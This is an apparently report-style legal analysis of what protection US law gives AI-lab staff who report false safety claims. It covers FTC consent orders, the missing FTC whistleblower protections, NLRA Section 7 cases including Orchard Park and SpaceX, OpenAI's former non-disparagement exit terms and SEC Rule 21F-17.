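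The FTC can hold a company to a promise that no law required it to make. It has policed privacy policies this way since the late 1990s, although no general federal law obliged companies to write them. It also charged companies that still claimed to belong to Safe Harbor, a voluntary arrangement for moving personal data from Europe to the United States, after they had let their membership lapse. By the same reasoning, an AI lab does not have to promise any tests, but if it tells customers that it ran them, it must have done so.

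A safety framework's promise about future tests is deceptive if the lab never meant to keep it, or if the lab keeps advertising it after abandoning the tests. If the lab changes its mind and says so, there may be no deception. A lab could also argue that hardly anybody chooses a chatbot because of a technical report on biological weapons. The presumption that safety claims are material would help the FTC, as would business customers who ask about testing before they buy, but no court has decided whether a false claim about catastrophic-risk tests is material to consumers.

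The FTC can sometimes act against missing systems even when a company has said nothing false. A practice is "unfair" if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. After hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the FTC could treat poor security as unfair. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required a "reasonable" security programme without specifying what the company had to do. An order to run "adequate" tests on AI models might fail for the same reason.

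### What a consent order adds

In a consent order, a company settles with the FTC, usually without admitting wrongdoing, and accepts duties that commonly last 20 years. The order gives the FTC much more financial leverage. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main method of recovering consumers' money. *Schakowsky, Menendez, Clarke Reintroduce Legislation to Restore FTC Authority* (2026), from Representative Schakowsky's office, describes a bill that members of Congress reintroduced in July 2026 to restore that method. But a company that violates an order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating its 2012 order.

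An FTC order also gives an employee something definite to report. Zatko could say that the order required Twitter to have a security programme and that the company didn't have one. Without the order, he would have had to argue that Twitter's security was bad enough to be unfair, or that it contradicted something Twitter had told its users.

### No protection for people who tell the FTC

The FTC Act does not ban retaliation against employees who report to the agency, and it offers them no reward. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the FTC with the SEC, the tax authority and OSHA. The other three could each offer at least some whistleblowers an award or help against retaliation, while the FTC could offer confidentiality. OSHA has no authority to take complaints of retaliation for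 reporting to the FTC.

Confidentiality also has limits. The FTC accepts anonymous reports. It told GAO that it warns people who give their names in confidence that their identity may come out in litigation, and that it typically asks courts to limit disclosure to the other side's outside lawyers. Even so, in a small safety team the content of a complaint may identify its author.

FTC officials told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate, or had limited what they said, because of non-disclosure agreements. Some agreements require the signer to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement, which gives the company time to prepare its answers. In a 2023 memo, the FTC's competition bureau said that contract terms are unenforceable if they impede its investigations, and the FTC took a similar view of contracts with franchise owners in a 2024 policy statement. Neither document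 has the legal force of the SEC's Rule 21F-17, under which the SEC brought eleven cases in the 2024 fiscal year.

Retaliation might still break some other law. FTC officials said it could in some circumstances violate the laws they enforce, and that in rare cases they might refer an attempt to silence a witness to the Justice Department as obstruction. A separate criminal statute forbids harming someone's livelihood for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Deceptive advertising is usually a civil matter, so that statute would seldom apply. A prosecution also would not by itself give the employee their job back.

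Zatko's lawyers evidently knew about the gap, since John Tye, the founder of Whistleblower Aid, told CNN that Zatko had filed with the SEC partly to gain federal whistleblower protection, as ABC17 News reported. Zatko filed about six months after Twitter dismissed him, too late for Dodd-Frank to make the dismissal unlawful. Sarbanes-Oxley might have protected his earlier complaints inside Twitter, which was then a listed company, but he settled. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Twitter agreed in June 2022 to pay him about $7 million, under terms that restricted what he could say publicly but allowed whistleblower complaints and testimony to Congress.

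### The bills to fill the gap

Representatives Jan Schakowsky and Lori Trahan have tried several times to give FTC whistleblowers rights like those of SEC whistleblowers. The *FTC Whistleblower Act of 2024*, a House bill, would cover any company under the FTC's jurisdiction, publicly traded or not. It would protect workers who report a suspected violation to the FTC, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate, and workers who testify about one or refuse to take part in it. The worker would need only a reasonable belief that there was a violation. The bill also expressly covers reports made as part of a worker's normal duties, which matters for an evaluator whose job is to find problems.

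The remedies go beyond Dodd-Frank's. A worker could sue in federal court for reinstatement and triple back pay under the contributing-factor test. The employer could not force the case into arbitration, enforce a non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement to stop a report, or hold the whistleblower to a non-compete clause. Whistleblowers would also be immune from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures.

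The bill would pay rewards on the same scale as Dodd-Frank's. Whistleblower Network News considers the guaranteed minimum reward, and a dedicated fund to pay for it, major improvements on the 2021 version. But the bill leaves money that goes to compensate consumers out of the reward calculation. Since the FTC can seldom fine a company for a first deception, the large awards would probably go to people who report breaches of an existing order, as Zatko did, and he might have earned millions. An employee who exposed a lab's first false safety report might get nothing.

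The bill would protect reports about violations of laws or final orders that the FTC enforces. An employee who reported a missing safeguard, such as a testing team, would therefore have to connect its absence to a deceptive claim, an unfair practice or an order. *Schakowsky, Trahan Reintroduce Legislation to Safeguard Whistleblowers and Consumers* (2024), from Representative Schakowsky's office, names Haugen as the kind of person the bill would help. Congress did not pass it. Schakowsky announced another bill in October 2026, which has a Republican sponsor, Thomas Kean.

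### Shane Jones and Attaullah Baig

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, wrote to the FTC in March 2024 about Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. In his own time, he had found that harmless prompts could produce sexualised pictures of women and that the tool would draw teenagers with assault rifles. His letter said Microsoft was marketing the product as safe for everyone, including children, despite knowing internally of systemic problems. Google's app store listed the app as suitable for all ages.

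Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to add a warning and change the age rating. He told CNBC that the product team received more than 1,000 feedback messages a day and had the resources to investigate only the worst problems. Microsoft said it had established channels for employees' concerns, and within days it blocked some of the prompts he had used.

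Jones's complaint was close to a textbook deception case because it contrasted Microsoft's public claim of safety with what the company allegedly knew. The FTC is not publicly known to have taken enforcement action over it. Microsoft's lawyers had earlier told Jones to delete an open letter about DALL-E 3, the underlying OpenAI model, and he did. He still worked at Microsoft when he wrote to the FTC, and if the company had fired him for it, the FTC Act would have given him no claim.

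Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, lost his job and sued its owner, Meta. He alleges that Meta ignored serious flaws in violation of its 2019 settlement with the FTC. According to Schneier (2025), in *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security*, the suit alleges that about 100,000 WhatsApp accounts were hacked each day in 2022 and that some 1,500 engineers could reach user data without leaving an audit trail. Meta disputes his account and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

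The timing of Baig's firing supports his claim of retaliation. Meta fired him in February 2025, less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg that he had reported the company to the SEC, and a month after he told Meta that he had filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). But reporting a breach of an FTC order gave him no claim for retaliation, so he had to sue under Sarbanes-Oxley and show that he reasonably believed he was reporting fraud or a violation of SEC rules.

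In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's suit but allowed him to try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reported that she found he had not alleged enough facts to show that he had reported a violation of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules, or the elements of securities or wire fraud. Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that she did not accept his security reports as reports about internal accounting controls. The judge in the SolarWinds case had reached a similar conclusion.

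By late October Baig was on the fourth version of his complaint. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good* reports that Meta asked the court to dismiss it permanently, arguing that it repeated theories the court had already rejected and still did not show that the managers accused of retaliating knew of his protected reports. The court may still let the case proceed, but Baig has spent more than a year arguing about whether his reports concerned shareholders, when the promise he says Meta broke was made to the FTC.

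### The 2026 investigation of AI companies

The FTC's interest in AI safety claims grew quickly in 2026. On 30 September, a senior official told Reuters about an industry-wide investigation (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Technology leaders had signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House the day before (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

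Two weeks later the agency sent both companies civil subpoenas, which a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies advertised with what they did, as it would in a deception case. The agency has not accused either company of breaking the law.

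On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, although the agency did not name them. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

An employee who receives a demand has to answer it truthfully unless they have a valid legal ground for refusing, such as the privilege against self-incrimination. They may bring a lawyer, and should probably bring their own, because the company's lawyer represents the company. A private contract does not excuse a witness from a lawful demand, so a non-disclosure agreement is a much smaller worry for them than for someone who volunteers information.

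Protection from dismissal is less certain. The FTC Act has no retaliation clause for witnesses either, so a witness would have to rely on state law. The public-policy exception to at-will employment is fairly strong for people who tell the truth under a legal duty. One of the first cases to recognise it, *Petermann v. Teamsters* (1959), involved a union employee in California who said the union had fired him for refusing to lie to a legislative committee. The protection varies by state, and an employer can still say it dismissed the witness for another reason.

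Someone who volunteers information has less legal protection. Federal trade-secret law gives them immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation, but it doesn't protect their job. Some state retaliation laws cover reports of deceptive practices, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out. An employee who is willing to talk but afraid of breaching their contract can ask the FTC to send a formal demand first, so that they are legally required to answer, though the agency can refuse.

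### The evaluator and the FTC

The evaluator's complaint fits consumer protection law better than it fits securities law. The lab published a false statement about safety tests, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the lab meant to deceive anyone or that investors cared. But the FTC Act gives the evaluator no remedy if the lab fires them for telling a manager, the FTC or a journalist.

An evaluator would be sensible to send the complaint to the SEC as well as the FTC, as Zatko did, before the lab acts, so that Dodd-Frank applies. Baig's difficulties suggest that the complaint should explain how the false claim deceived investors, and that the evaluator should tell the managers who could fire them about the complaint in writing. If the lab is listed, the same explanation could mean that Sarbanes-Oxley covers the complaint to the FTC.

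The FTC Act gives contractors no more protection than it gives employees. The 2024 bill would probably have helped contractors, since it refers to "individuals" rather than employees. It would have done less for evaluators at outside testing organisations. Several of these organisations are nonprofits, which mostly fall outside the FTC's jurisdiction, so the bill might not have stopped one from firing a staff member to keep a lab's goodwill.

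If the lab is about to release a model that could help someone kill a great many people, the evaluator could report an unfair practice to the FTC even if the lab has said nothing false. The victims need not be the lab's customers. In 2019 the FTC used its unfairness power against Retina-X, whose phone-monitoring apps could be used to stalk people who had never bought them. The FTC would still have to show that the release was likely to cause substantial injury, which is difficult when the danger is a small chance of an enormous disaster. The FTC can investigate the lab, but it cannot protect the evaluator's job.

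## SpaceX, Google and the National Labor Relations Act

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives rights to most private-sector employees, whether or not they have a union. Section 7 lets them act together for "mutual aid or protection", and employers may not dismiss them for it. Employees don't have to show that the employer broke any other law or misled anyone. They can sometimes take their complaint to a journalist, which neither the securities laws nor the FTC Act protects. But the complaint has to concern their own working conditions, and a warning about danger to the public usually doesn't.

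### What Section 7 requires

Section 7 usually doesn't protect an employee who acts alone, because it covers only "concerted" activity. Meyers Industries fired Kenneth Prill, a truck driver, after he complained about his brakes, refused to drive the truck and asked state inspectors to look at it. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, decided that Prill had acted only for himself, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1987. One person's complaint can still count as concerted if they are voicing a group's concern or trying to get colleagues to act.

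The Board has changed its position on how much evidence of group action it needs. It took a narrow view in 2019 and a broader one in *Miller Plastic Products* (2023), when it decided to consider all the circumstances. The broader view may not last. Crystal Carey, the Board's general counsel, decides which cases to prosecute, and she announced in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) that she would urge the Board to revisit *Miller Plastic*.

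The activity must also concern the employees' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), a Texas paper company had stopped its workers from handing out a union newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers, because employees may try to improve their lot by appealing to legislators, agencies and others outside the workplace. But it added that Section 7 does not cover an activity if its connection to the employees' jobs is too "attenuated".

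Employees can also lose protection through disloyalty. The leading case is *NLRB v. Electrical Workers Local 1229* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard*. During a dispute over a new contract, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes and never mentioned the dispute. The station fired them, and the Supreme Court upheld the firings because the technicians had attacked the company's product without connecting it to their working conditions.

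Making that connection doesn't always protect workers. Workers at a Jimmy John's franchise in Minnesota campaigned for paid sick leave with posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick employees. The Board sided with the workers, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the posters were disloyal and that the franchise could fire the people responsible. A public warning that an AI model is unsafe is also an attack on the employer's product, so AI lab staff who issue one face a serious risk of losing protection in the same way.

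Employees also lose protection for statements that are deliberately or recklessly false, but not for honest mistakes. On this point, Section 7 is at least as protective as the reasonable-belief test in most whistleblower laws.

### When the danger is to somebody else

On 4 July 2002 it was extremely hot in a nursing home near Buffalo, New York. The home had sent four patients to hospital that week, and others were lethargic and taking off their clothes. Two employees, Kathleen Reed and Carol Gunnersen, called the state's patient-care hotline, with Reed posing as a patient's relative. The home fired Reed and suspended Gunnersen.

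The NLRB ruled against the two employees, three votes to two, in *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc. d/b/a Waters of Orchard Park* (2004). The majority agreed that the two had acted together and commended them for it, but held that they had acted for the patients and not for themselves, as both had testified. One member of the majority wrote separately that the Act is "not a general whistleblowers' statute". He compared the patients' wellbeing to the goods a factory makes, which workers may care about but which are not a condition of their employment.

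Health workers had won earlier cases when the danger to patients came from something that also affected their own work. In one, a head nurse had contributed to a report that raised staffing concerns with a hospital accreditation body. In another, an ambulance driver and a medical technician had refused to take out an ambulance that lacked proper equipment. The *Orchard Park* majority accepted both decisions and said Reed and Gunnersen might have had a case if they had complained that their own thirst kept them from caring for patients. Reed had told the hotline that the staff had no water and that she was very hot, so the majority seems to have read her complaint rather narrowly.

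The Board made a similar distinction in *Five Star Transportation* (2007). Drivers in Belchertown, Massachusetts, had written to their school district urging it not to give Five Star a bus contract, and the company later refused to hire them. The 1st Circuit's *Transportation Div., et al v. NLRB* (2008) describes fifteen letters that varied widely in content and tone. The Board ruled for six drivers, whose letters raised concerns about their own employment, but it did not protect letters that dealt only with the children's safety. The appeals court upheld the ruling for the six.

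Another school bus driver did better because the danger she reported was to the drivers. According to the NLRB's *Cincinnati, Ohio*, students had been kicking, punching and spitting at drivers, and management had not responded to the drivers' complaints. The driver described this to a local television reporter, and the company fired her after the interview aired. The Board's regional office took up her case, and the company settled just before the trial.

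The Board widened Section 7 somewhat in *American Federation for Children* (2023), which protects employees who act for people outside the workforce if the employees could benefit too. That might protect a lab's staff when they speak up for its contractors, but it doesn't obviously cover speaking up for the public. No publicly known Board decision has overruled *Orchard Park*.

Technology workers have tested how far Section 7 covers protests about what their employers' products do. In 2019 Google fired several employee activists, including three who had protested against its work for the U.S. border agency. Google said they had broken its data-security rules. The office of the Board's general counsel first declined to prosecute Google over those three firings, then changed its position in 2021, after President Biden replaced the general counsel. The Board never ruled on whether Section 7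 covered the protests.

A Board attorney concluded, however, that Microsoft could lawfully fire two workers who organised a protest at its headquarters over the war in Gaza, because the protest was not clearly enough tied to their work, according to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*. Both the Google and Microsoft decisions came from prosecutors, not the Board, so neither is a precedent. But they suggest that a worker's chances depend a good deal on who the general counsel is.

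### Exclusions, deadlines and remedies

The Act excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors. A supervisor uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct other workers, and a manager helps to make company policy. Most engineers and researchers are neither. But the Act probably doesn't protect the head of a lab's testing team or a senior employee who decides what goes into its safety framework, and they often know best whether the lab has kept its promises.

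An employee has six months to file a charge, about the same as under Sarbanes-Oxley, but cannot take the case to a jury as Sarbanes-Oxley allows. Only the general counsel can prosecute, and if she declines, the employee cannot ask a court to overrule her.

If she prosecutes, her office must show that the protected activity was a motivating factor in the dismissal. The employer can then win by showing, on the balance of the evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley would require clear and convincing evidence. In September 2026 the Board also made it easier for employers to punish misconduct during protected activity, as Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* explains. If an employee copies confidential files while organising a complaint, the lab can argue that it would have dismissed them for the copying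 alone.

The usual remedy is reinstatement and back pay, minus what the employee earned elsewhere. The employee receives no punitive damages or reward. A good AI engineer may find a well-paid job within weeks, so the lab might owe very little.

Since its *Thryv* decision in 2022, the Board has also ordered employers to pay for direct and foreseeable losses, such as medical bills after a worker loses health insurance. Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* lists *Thryv* among the precedents now at risk. Carey notes that courts have repeatedly struck down these wider remedies. But the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld them in 2025, so they may last longest where most of the AI labs are.

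### Gagging clauses and the new Board

The Board's best-known ruling on severance agreements is *McLaren Macomb* (2023). A Michigan hospital had furloughed eleven employees during the pandemic and offered them money to sign agreements with confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the employer, even if it is based on public facts. According to the 6th Circuit's *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, an administrative judge had found the agreements lawful, partly because they were "voluntary" and did not affect benefits the workers had already earned. The Board disagreed, holding that an employer breaks the law by offering employees an agreement that broadly waives their Section 7 rights, whether or not they sign.

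The ruling applies to many of the clauses that technology companies have used, and probably to some of the exit terms that OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign. It protects former employees' freedom to discuss working conditions and to help colleagues or the Board, but doesn't give them a general right to criticise the company. It generally doesn't cover former supervisors, and a company can still use a narrower clause to protect real trade secrets.

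*McLaren Macomb* still stands, but the Board may soon overrule it, as Carey has asked it to do in a case about a radiology practice. Until then, the Board's regional offices must keep applying the decision, as the law firm Jackson Lewis advised employers in September 2026. The Board is not publicly known to have overruled it since.

Republicans now hold three of the four filled seats on the Board, which gives them the three votes it traditionally requires to overturn a precedent. The Board had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025, after President Trump dismissed a Democratic member, Gwynne Wilcox. The Senate restored the Board's quorum that December, and in August 2026 it confirmed a third Republican, as Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reported.

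The Board is also less independent of the president than it used to be. In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Wilcox's challenge to her dismissal (Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*), so the ruling that allowed the dismissal stands.

Some workers now avoid the Board even when they are winning. Stanford University's resident assistants won the right to hold a union election in September 2026, then withdrew their petition on the eve of the vote. According to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*, they feared giving the Board a chance to overturn the precedent they relied on. An AI worker with a promising safety case might face the same choice. Precedents on danger to the public are already unfavourable, but the Board could use such a case to narrow what counts as concerted activity.

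### The SpaceX open letter

Eight SpaceX engineers had a more conventional Section 7 case than the Google and Microsoft protesters, because they were complaining about their own workplace. In June 2022 they helped write an open letter to management about Elon Musk's Twitter posts, some of them sexually explicit, and their effect at work. SpaceX fired four of the engineers the day after the letter circulated. It then investigated who else had helped, and fired the other four after they admitted helping, according to Santiago (2026), in *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration*.

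The engineers filed charges with the Board that November. In January 2024 one of the Board's regional directors issued a complaint accusing SpaceX of illegally interrogating, surveilling and retaliating against workers, as Fortune (2024) reported.

SpaceX sued the Board the next day. It argued that the Board was unconstitutional because the law limited the president's power to remove its members and judges, and because the members acted as prosecutor, legislator and judge in the same case. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, put the Board's case on hold. In August 2025 it ruled that the Board's structure was probably unlawful. Amazon and other companies have brought similar suits.

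SpaceX eventually avoided the Board's jurisdiction through another of its arguments, that it was legally an airline. Airlines and railroads come under the Railway Labor Act, which protects union organising but lacks the National Labor Relations Act's broad right for workers to act together without a union. Jennifer Abruzzo, the Board's general counsel under President Biden, rejected this argument. President Trump fired her in January 2025, and her acting successor joined SpaceX in asking the Fifth Circuit to let another agency, the National Mediation Board, give its opinion.

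In *53 NMB No. 8* (2026), the National Mediation Board agreed with SpaceX. The engineers had argued that Congress never extended the railway law to space travel, and that SpaceX carries only customers it selects, whereas an airline serves the public. The board replied that rockets pass through the same airspace as planes, and that it had already applied the law to helicopters, which were also barely in use when Congress added airlines to the law in 1936. It treated SpaceX as open to the public because the company's website quotes prices for shared launches and invites customers to email the sales team. It also found that SpaceX carries mail for the government, because the company takes letters and care packages to astronauts.

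The helicopter comparison is reasonable, but publishing an email address is a weak reason to treat a rocket company as a public carrier. The labour board accepted the opinion, and no court has reviewed it. A regional director dismissed the engineers' charges in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX*, 2026), and the general counsel's office rejected their challenge on 14 May (Campbell, *NLRB General Counsel Affirms Dismissal Of SpaceX Suit*, 2026). The case had lasted three and a half years, and the Board never held a hearing on why SpaceX fired the engineers.

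The engineers are still suing SpaceX under California law. SpaceX tried to move the case into private arbitration, but Santiago reports that the Ninth Circuit refused in November 2026 by two votes to one. A 2021 federal law lets workers who allege sexual harassment go to court even if they have signed an arbitration agreement. An engineer fired for complaining about an untested AI model would not have this exception.

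### What the SpaceX case means for xAI

SpaceX now owns xAI, so xAI's staff may have lost Section 7 protection along with the rocket engineers, but they have a good argument that they still have it. The National Mediation Board limited its conclusion to SpaceX and its employees "involved in space transportation operations", a poor description of someone who tests a chatbot. In a footnote, the Board also discusses a 1963 case about employees of the airline Pan Am who maintained a nuclear research station. The Ninth Circuit held that the railway law didn't cover them because their work had nothing to do with transport.

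However, the labour board has described its position more broadly. Its regional director wrote that it "lacks jurisdiction over the Employer", and Bloomberg took the letter as a sign that the Board will avoid future cases against SpaceX. The Board had already dropped a separate case in December 2025 over confidentiality rules and other terms in SpaceX's severance and arbitration agreements.

An xAI employee would have to persuade the NLRB's general counsel to make the nuclear-station argument. If the general counsel refused, the employee could not go to court, so relying on Section 7 alone would be unwise. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that a former xAI engineer has sued, saying the company fired him for raising safety concerns.

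### Is safety testing a working condition?

If the evaluator in the test case acts alone in reporting the missing tests, Section 7 almost certainly doesn't protect them, for the same reason it didn't protect Kenneth Prill.

If two colleagues join in and all three sign a letter to the manager, they are acting together, so whether they are protected depends on what the letter is about. If they write that the lab is misleading the public, they probably won't be protected, because the public's interest in honest safety reports is like the patients' interest in a cool nursing home. They have a much better chance if they write, "We have to test these models without the staff or tools to do it, and a public report now says that we did."

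The argument for protecting the second letter is that these employees' job is to test models for danger, so a lack of testing tools is a defect in their working conditions, just as a badly equipped ambulance was for its crew. The appeals court in the ambulance case said that missing medical equipment affects both the patient's welfare and the health worker's conditions. It added that employees keep their protection even if they complain only about the patient, as long as the situation relates to a working condition. The lab's false report also affects the evaluators personally, since future employers may hold them responsible for tests that never took place.

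The two dissenters in *Orchard Park* would have gone further, reasoning that patient care could not be separated from nurses' working conditions because caring for patients was the nurses' work. They also quoted the law professor Cynthia Estlund, who argued in 1992 that Section 7 should protect employees who share concerns about how their work affects the world. Estlund's standard would cover practically any joint warning from a lab's safety staff.

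A lab would answer that a model's safety is a product feature and that choosing which tests to run is a business decision. It could add that the ambulance crew risked a lawsuit or the loss of the technician's licence if they went out without the right equipment, whereas AI evaluators have no licence at risk. These are fair points against Estlund's view, which no Board majority has adopted. They are weaker against a complaint about staff and tools, because the *Orchard Park* majority accepted that employees may complain about both.

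A complaint about the missing team is therefore stronger under Section 7, although the laws on fraud and deception favour a complaint about the lab's false statement. A group that wants protection under both kinds of law should put both complaints in the same letter.

The evaluators could send that letter to a regulator too, since *Eastex* lets employees seek help outside the company. They could also speak to the journalist, as the bus driver did. But they would need to focus on their own work, avoid exaggeration and leave out trade secrets. If a headline described a reckless lab and its dangerous model without mentioning the evaluators' working conditions, the lab would compare them to the technicians in *Jefferson Standard*.

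The Act applies whether or not the lab is publicly traded. It doesn't protect self-employed contractors, but it does protect people who work for a staffing agency, because they are the agency's employees. It also covers the staff of outside testing organisations, including most nonprofits. They might be able to rely on *Five Star* against the lab as well, because the bus drivers in that case worked for a different company when they wrote their letters. The lab could be breaking the law if it later refused to hire testers because they had jointly complained about their working conditions. Ending the testing organisation's contract would be harder to challenge, since the Act protects employees and not their employers' business.

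If the lab has said nothing false, and the evaluators warn only that a model could help someone kill a great many people, their case is close to *Orchard Park*. The evaluators would be in danger themselves, but as members of the public, not as employees. Their case might be stronger if they could truthfully say that the lab has ordered them to approve the model without time to check it.

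## OpenAI's exit agreements and contracts that bar disclosure

A company can use a contract to keep employees quiet even after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing staff a "general release" to sign, promising never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Kelsey Piper, a reporter for Vox, revealed the terms that month. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's finding that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. Staff who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Willison (2024) quotes Piper as saying this was likely worth millions of dollars.

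Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign the exit agreement. Sayidali and colleagues estimate that he risked nearly $2 million in equity. Because he had not signed, he could talk about the agreement without breaching it, unlike those who had.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published leaked documents on how OpenAI had pressed people to sign, which Business Insider summarises in *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024). Some employees had seven days to decide. Altman had signed company papers that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity or stop former staff from selling it. Executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so this doesn't prove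 that he knew about the provision, but it does show that the provision was not just a stray line in a form.

OpenAI's legal position was uncertain. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and a company that hands over what it already owes has given nothing new. But OpenAI could have argued from those earlier papers that it had never owed the equity unconditionally. No court decided the question, because OpenAI backed down first.

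On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee, so anyone who had negotiated that promise remained bound. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, and quoted an apology from the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

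### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, less than two weeks after the company's apology. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

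The signers asked AI companies for four commitments, including to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to stop threatening people's vested equity over such criticism. They also asked companies to give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and to let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.

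In their fourth and most far-reaching request, the signers asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but argued that until it does, employees should remain free to go to the public. A company might reasonably worry about who decides that a process has failed. If the board considers an employee's complaint and rejects it, the employee may think the process failed while the board thinks it worked.

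The Spokesman-Review quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial", which committed the company to none of the four.

The next challenge relied on existing law. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers had asked the SEC chair, in a letter dated 1 July 2024, to act on a formal complaint about OpenAI's agreements. The lawyers alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to give up whistleblower awards. The complaint covered employment and severance agreements as well as the exit papers already in the news.

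Senator Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, wrote to Altman a month later (Grassley, 2024). He asked for the revised agreements, and asked how many employees had sought permission to speak to federal authorities and whether OpenAI had granted it. His letter also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. Employees with concerns about those tests were working under the agreements that the whistleblowers described.

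No SEC case against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the complaint and closed it. OpenAI changed its agreements after bad publicity, but the law that had allowed it to propose the original terms stayed the same, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. Another lab could therefore still offer similar terms.

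### When a court will refuse to enforce a contract

When a whistleblower argues that a contract should not bind them, American judges usually weigh the interest in enforcing it against the public policy the contract would defeat.

In 1972, a federal appeals court ruled that a promise of secrecy could not be used to hide a possible crime. An oil driller had hired the surveying firm Sperry-Sun to measure a well and keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well slanted under a neighbour's land, and Sperry-Sun told the neighbour rather than the government. The driller sued for breach of contract and lost.

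Employees who take many documents have had less success. Mary Cafasso, an employee of the defence contractor General Dynamics, copied almost eleven gigabytes of company files while preparing to accuse it of defrauding the government. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The court saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers, but would not apply one to Cafasso because she had copied so much without showing why she needed it.

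An AI evaluator who reports that a lab lied about its tests could probably rely on the Sperry-Sun ruling if the lie broke the law. The ruling would help less if the lab had skipped tests that no law required, because the contract would then conceal a danger rather than a crime. Either way, the evaluator should take only the few documents needed to prove the claim.

### What the SEC forbids

SEC Rule 21F-17 is clearer than these judge-made exceptions. The rule, listed in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The main exception protects what clients tell their lawyers.

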